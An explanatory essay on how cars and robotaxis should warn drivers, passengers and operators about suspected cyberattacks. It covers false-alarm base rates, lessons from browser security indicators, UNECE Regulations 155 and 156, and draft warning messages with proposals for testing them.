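A car can check its sensors against one another. If satellite navigation places the car in a field while the cameras show a street, at least one of them is wrong. The cause could be an attack, but tall buildings can also disturb satellite signals, and a dirty lens can make a camera disagree with the radar. Agreement doesn't prove the car is secure, since an attacker may have reached the computer that combines the readings.

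A warning light can mislead people even when it works correctly. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers imitated the radio signal from a tyre-pressure sensor, and the car warned its driver about a tyre that was fine.

All these checks can pass during an attack, so the most a car can accurately report is something like "No problem found at 14:05", a much weaker statement than a green shield marked "Secure".

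### Why nearly all alarms would be false

Attacks on cars in everyday traffic seem to be very rare, so even an excellent detector would mostly raise false alarms. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has reliable ones. Suppose that:

- one trip in 10 million involves an attack
- the detector catches 99% of attacks
- it raises one false alarm per 10,000 trips

Over 10 million trips, the detector would raise an average of 0.99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A passenger who saw the alarm would therefore have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a hacked car (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,000)).

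| Assumptions | Real alarms per 10 million trips | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| The detector catches every attack | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One false alarm per million trips | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| One false alarm per 10 million trips | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| One attack per 100,000 trips | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

Catching the last 1% of attacks barely makes an alarm more believable. Reducing false alarms helps a lot, but engineers would have to make them a thousand times rarer before an alarm was as likely to be real as false.

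The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from one in 10 million to about one in 1,000. That is high enough to justify having someone examine the car, but too low to justify a passenger climbing out on an elevated road.

The same arithmetic shows why a permanent green light would not help passengers. The light would be right on nearly every trip even if it were connected to no detector, because 9,999,999 of the 10 million trips involve no attack. With a working detector, the chance of an attack while the light is green would be one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, a difference that no passenger could use. Even this assumes that the detector catches 99% of future attacks, but developers can test it only on attacks they know of or can imagine.

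### Should passengers or the operator hear first?

An operator with 400,000 rides a week, about Waymo's figure in February 2026, would get 40 false alarms a week at this rate and a real attack about every 25 weeks. Someone who took 500 rides a year would see a false alarm about once in 20 years, so passengers would have little chance to get used to them. But nearly every passenger who saw a warning would be reacting to an attack that wasn't happening. The operator's staff, however, might stop taking alarms seriously, since they would see about 2,000 false ones a year and only two real ones.

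Staff can use evidence that a passenger doesn't have, such as whether the alarm started just after a software update. Suppose they correctly dismiss 99% of false alarms and wrongly dismiss 5% of real ones. Over 10 million trips, this would leave 10 false alarms and 0.94 real ones. Only about 9% of the warnings that reach passengers would be real, but staff would have kept 990 false ones from reaching them.

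Alarms from several cars at once are much stronger evidence. If 40 false alarms a week occurred independently, five would practically never fall within the same ten minutes. A cluster like that points to a common cause, though that could be a faulty update rather than an attack.

Checking also takes time. In two minutes, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.7 kilometres, and that is far too long to wait if someone is interfering with the brakes. If the only evidence is odd network traffic, the operator should check before warning passengers, but if the car is behaving dangerously, it should warn people immediately. The car can also slow down or head for a safe stopping place before anyone knows the cause. Passengers will notice this, so the screen should tell them that the car is stopping for a check.

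Even if the manufacturer is monitoring the car, a driver at Level 2 or 3 can't wait for an operator. The driver needs an instruction within seconds, and following it must do little harm if the alarm is false.

### When an attacker controls the screen

An attacker who controls the screen can remove a real warning, show a false one or display a reassuring green shield, and nothing else on that screen can reveal the deception. In the robotaxi experiment by Alam and colleagues, the ransom demand appeared on the same tablet that passengers used to read notifications and call for help.

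*Information Security Analysis in the Passenger-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* (Bakhtina and Matulevičius, 2021) cites earlier work that identified infotainment systems as the part of a car with the greatest potential for attacks on its network. The paper analyses a driverless taxi service in which passengers can communicate through a tablet in the cabin, which is part of the vehicle's system, or an app on their phone, which is part of the service provider's. If the tablet were hacked, the app could therefore still show the passenger different information, as long as the provider's system doesn't simply pass on whatever the car reports.

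| Remedy | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A warning light on separate hardware | Someone has hacked the screen | The detector misses the attack, or nobody notices the light |
| Confirmation by phone | Someone has hacked the screen or the car | Someone has also hacked the operator, or the phone has no signal |
| A call from the operator | The passenger needs to ask questions | The caller is an impostor, or too many passengers need help |

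A separate warning light would have its own small processor and take no commands from the infotainment system. It could be no more reliable than the detector that triggers it. Passengers also might not know what the light means, and an attacker could put a message on the screen telling them to ignore it. A printed card beside the light would help, because an attacker couldn't change it remotely. The card could read, "If this light is on, do not follow the screen. Call this number." It could also give the car's number and warn that the company never asks for payment during a ride.

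Phone confirmation suits robotaxis because most passengers used an app to order the ride. Passengers also need to know what to do if the phone and the car's screen disagree. Calling the operator from the app is probably the best choice. However, UNECE lists attacks on the servers that support the cars, and an intruder there might falsify the messages on both the phone and the screen.

A phone call with a person is the most flexible remedy but the hardest to provide for a whole fleet. In Wuhan, some passengers struggled to reach anyone after many cars stopped at once. Passengers should place the call themselves, using the app or the printed number, because they can't easily verify who is calling them.

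None of this helps much at 130 km/h, when a driver can't compare a phone with a dashboard. The driver needs a separate light and sound for urgent warnings, and steering and brakes that still respond.

### What happened to the browser padlock

For many years, web browsers used a padlock beside the web address as a permanent security symbol. It showed that the connection was encrypted, so outsiders couldn't read or alter what passed between the browser and the site. A dishonest site could still have a padlock, because fraudsters can also set up encrypted connections.

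According to Winaero's *Google Chrome replaces the “Lock” icon in the address bar*, Google found that only 11% of users knew what Chrome's padlock icon meant, and the average user took it as a sign that the website was safe.

People also failed to notice when the signs of encryption were missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Stuart Schechter and others removed them from a bank's website during an experiment, and no participant withheld their password. The researchers then removed a personal image that customers were supposed to look for before logging in. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

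Chrome 117 replaced the padlock with a settings symbol in September 2023, a change Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023). Encryption had become normal, so the padlock no longer distinguished one site from another. Chrome Unboxed quotes Google comparing an old Internet Explorer pop-up, which announced that a connection was secure, to the "Everything's Okay" alarm in *The Simpsons*. Google also reasoned that security should be the default state, according to BetaNews' *Google is changing the lock icon in Chrome*. TechSpot points out that Chrome still warns people when a connection is not secure.

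Warnings can work better than a permanent symbol, but their design matters. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. People ignored about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption but only about a third of Firefox's. The two browsers had different users as well as different warnings, so wording alone can't explain the gap.

In 2015, Felt and others redesigned Chrome's warning with simpler text and a prominent button for returning to safety. Far more people heeded the new warning, but most still didn't understand the threat. A good warning can evidently change what people do without teaching them much about security.

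In a brain-imaging experiment from the same year, Bonnie Anderson and others found that people's visual response to a security warning dropped sharply the second time they saw it. The response dropped less when the warning's appearance changed.

### Does this apply to a moving car?

A green shield in a car would have much the same problems as the padlock. It would be on nearly all the time, so passengers would learn nothing from it, and some would probably take it to mean that the car drives safely. A driver might even watch the road less because of it.

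The research on warnings is harder to apply to cars. A browser can cover the whole page until the user responds, and someone who closes the page loses very little. A car travelling at speed has no similarly safe option, because stopping in a motorway lane can kill people and having a driver take over suddenly is also risky.

A browser can establish for certain that a site's security certificate has expired, whereas a car can usually detect only that something may be wrong. Changing a warning's appearance to keep people's attention is also a poor idea for drivers, who need to recognise the warning at a glance.

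Drivers would get used to a security warning more slowly than web users do, because they would rarely see one. With one false alarm per 10,000 trips, someone who made 1,000 trips a year would see a false one about once a decade. But the warning would appear among other dashboard lights, and a driver who has ignored an orange engine light for months might also ignore an orange security shield.

The experience with browsers applies best before the car sets off. If a software check fails then, the car can stay parked and display the reason. A false alarm at that point delays the passenger by a few minutes and means changing cars.

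### Four ways to inform people

| Form | Example | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent indicator | A green shield on the dashboard | Very little | It looks the same whether or not the detector works |
| Warning tied to an action | "Steer and brake yourself" | An immediate decision | A false alarm can cause harm |
| Notice after an incident or update | A message in the app the next day | Explaining what happened and what has changed | It comes too late to prevent harm |
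| Label at purchase | A rating on the window sticker | Choosing between cars | It goes out of date |

A display can still show technical details that a mechanic or a careful owner may find useful, such as the software version and the date of the last check. These fit better in a menu than permanently on the main screen.

The Security and Privacy in Your Car (SPY Car) bill, proposed by US senators, would have shown buyers a "cyber dashboard" on a new car's window sticker. The office of Senator Blumenthal, one of the sponsors, described it as an evaluation of how well each car protected its owner's security and privacy beyond minimum standards. The road-safety regulator NHTSA would have set it up in consultation with the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection.

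The proposal appeared in the U.S. Senate's *SPY Car Act of 2015* (2015). Senator Edward Markey introduced it again as the *SPY Car Act of 2017* (2017) and the *SPY Car Act of 2019* (2019). All three versions would have given carmakers two years to add the label once the security rules were final. The two later bills got no further than referral to the Senate's commerce committee, according to ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.1806 in Other Congresses*. LegiScan's *SPY Car Act of 2019* (2019) lists the 2019 bill as dead, with two Democrats as its only sponsors.

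A security rating is harder to maintain than a crash-test rating because a car's software, unlike its steel, changes after the test, and so do attackers' methods. If a car earns five stars in March and researchers find a serious flaw in June, its sticker still shows five stars, even if a three-star rival doesn't have the flaw. Printing a date and a link to the current rating on the sticker would help. A guaranteed end date for security updates might be even more useful, because a buyer can understand it and later check whether the company kept its promise.

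Robotaxi passengers never see a window sticker, so an operator would have to show the rating in its app before the ride. One experiment provides some evidence on how people respond to such a rating. It also tested how a company should behave after an attack.

### How a company responds to an attack

In *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust*, Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and Morgan (2023) showed online participants an animated ride in a self-driving car. Before the ride, participants read a review that gave the car star ratings for ten features, including comfort and running costs. Its "cyber" rating was 0.8, 3.3 or 4.8 out of 5. The researchers explained that the car met the legal minimum at all three ratings.

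The car drove well for four scenes, overtaking a bus or waiting behind it. In the fifth, warning icons flashed, an alarm sounded, and the speedometer swung between 0 and 100 mph while the car continued at 30 mph. A message then explained that a cyberattack was the cause. Finally, some participants read four positive statements about the company's response, and others read four negative ones.

Trust dropped steeply after the attack. Before people knew how the company had responded, the star rating affected their trust in the car (p = 0.02) but not in the company. In the final measurements, the rating had no significant effect on either (p = 0.37 for the car and 0.44 for the company). A positive response from the company significantly raised trust in both.

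The 54 people with usable answers were spread across six groups, about nine per group. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues calculate that they would need 163 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The small sample may therefore explain why they found no final effect from the star rating, although it was large enough to detect an effect from the company's response.

This is encouraging for honest companies but less so for their customers, because a company could presumably earn the same trust with a well-written apology and no repair. Participants could not check the four statements, and the dashboard had malfunctioned in the same way for everyone. To test this, researchers could pair the same friendly statement with a company that fixed the flaw and one that did not, and give participants a way to find out which company had fixed it.

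### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 require

UNECE's Regulation 155 governs how manufacturers protect their cars from cyberattacks. It applies in countries that use the UN system for approving vehicles, which include EU members but not the United States. Manufacturers must continually monitor for attacks, including on cars already on the road, and respond to serious threats within a reasonable time. The cars must be able to detect and prevent attacks and provide data for investigators.

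The manufacturer must report what it has found, including new attacks, at least once a year to the authority that approves its vehicles. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's cybersecurity certificate, which lasts three years at most. The main text of the regulation does not require anyone to inform drivers, owners or passengers about an attack.

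Software updates come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which does include some duties towards users. Before an update over a wireless connection, Regulation 156 requires that the user can learn:

- the purpose of the update
- any changes to the car's functions
- how long it should take
- which functions may be unavailable in the meantime
- any instructions for carrying it out safely

After an update, the user must be able to find out whether it worked and what has changed. If the update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

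These duties leave gaps. The stated purpose of an update "could include" whether it is for security, so a manufacturer may not have to tell the owner that it fixes a vulnerability. A message that the update succeeded also doesn't show whether anyone exploited the vulnerability beforehand. In a robotaxi, the "user" is presumably the operator, so passengers may not be told anything.

In April 2026, a UN task force proposed revised guidance on Regulation 156. The guidance covers user notification, among other topics, and GlobalAutoRegs describes it as non-mandatory.

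### How much should a company reveal?

Security teams have good reasons to keep some information private. If a message showed which check had failed, an attacker could adjust an attack on their own car until the message stopped appearing. Even an alarm that didn't identify the check would give the attacker some of this feedback. Regulation 156 provides for secrecy in one case, by having manufacturers tell the approval authority confidentially how they protect a car's software version numbers from tampering.

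Attackers can also exploit the warnings themselves. If cars stop whenever they detect a suspected attack, someone who can trigger false alarms can stop a whole fleet without controlling the steering. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment in which a false tyre warning was fairly harmless, but they raise the concern that someone might exploit a driver's reaction to such a message. An alarm should therefore trigger the mildest response that is safe.

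Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Taiwan's Central News Agency in September 2026 that hacking was the biggest risk with robotaxis and might force them to stop until engineers had solved the problem. But she thought that well-supported autonomous vehicles could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers. If she is right about their safety, a badly worded warning could make the roads more dangerous by leading people to drive themselves instead.

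A company can also keep security problems secret for a less respectable reason, to avoid embarrassment. People can't judge a service's security if they hear about attacks only when a car stops in public. Five months after the Wuhan outage, Baidu had still not published the cause, so its passengers couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the problem.

What people need to know, and how urgently, depends on their situation. Someone in a car affected by an attack needs an instruction at once, but doesn't need the technical cause. Within days, that person should learn what happened, whether the attacker took personal data and what the company has changed. The public and other manufacturers can wait for the technical details until engineers have fixed the flaw, but the company should commit to a date for releasing them, because otherwise it may never do so.

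### Draft messages for a suspected attack

Nobody has tested the messages proposed below. Only the last mentions tampering, because nearly all alarms about tampering would be false and the right response to tampering is much the same as to an ordinary fault.

At Level 2, the driver should already be watching the road. The car would show and speak this message:

> **Steer and brake yourself.**  
> Driver assistance is switching off. Pull over when it is safe.

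The explanation would follow once the car was parked:

> **Call us before you drive on.**  
> The car has found a possible problem with its computers. Our number is on the card in the glovebox.

A warning should tell the driver what to do. In the simulator experiment with four groups of drivers, the warning with an instruction to slow down worked better than the one about possible distraction. Drivers also shouldn't have to read about the car's computers while travelling at high speed.

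At Level 3, an immediate handover could be more dangerous than a false alarm. If the car is still driving normally, the message should get the driver ready to take over:

> **Look at the road. Put your hands on the wheel.**  
> The car is still driving. You may need to take over soon.

If the car then finds it can't continue safely, it should issue its usual takeover request, which the driver already knows. The car should skip the preparation if it is already leaving its lane.

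In a robotaxi, the passenger needs to know what the car is doing and how to check that the message is genuine:

> **This car is pulling over so our staff can check it.**  
> Keep your belt on. We will tell you when it is safe to get out.  
> You should have the same message in your app. If not, call us from the app.

Once staff have good evidence that someone has tampered with the screen, they should be more direct. This message would appear only on the phone:

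> **Ignore the screen in your car. Someone has tampered with it.**  
> We are trying to stop the car in a safe place. Keep your belt on.  
> Do not pay anyone or enter a password. Call us from this app if you need help.

"We are trying to stop the car" is less comforting than "We are stopping the car", but the operator may not know whether the car will respond. The instruction about getting out depends on someone at the company watching the car's surroundings. If nobody is, the message should contain the safety advice itself, as a breakdown message would.

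### How to test them

An online survey could test cheaply whether people understand the messages. Researchers would show each message for a few seconds and ask participants what they would do next. If many say they would get out of a moving robotaxi, or that the Level 3 car has stopped driving, the researchers need to change the wording before testing it in a simulator.

The simulator test should include a real attack, an ordinary fault with the same symptoms, and a false alarm in a car with no fault. It should measure what people do in each case, such as how soon they look at the road, whether they stop safely, and whether they leave the car in traffic. A message that makes everyone stop during an attack should not count as a success if it causes as many dangerous stops during false alarms.

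Researchers should also test robotaxi passengers with conflicting messages on the car's screen and their phones. Some passengers would see reassurance on the screen and a warning on the phone, and others the reverse. The results would show whether people notice the conflict. Experience with missing browser indicators gives some reason to doubt that they would.

To compare messages, researchers would need larger groups than most experiments on hacked cars have used. If 60% of people responded correctly to one message and 80% to another, researchers would need about 80 people per message to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

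Participants should not expect an attack, so Marcinkiewicz and colleagues left cybersecurity out of their initial description and explained the study's purpose at the end. Because each person can react unprepared only once, researchers should use the first alarm for their main comparison and treat later ones as practice.
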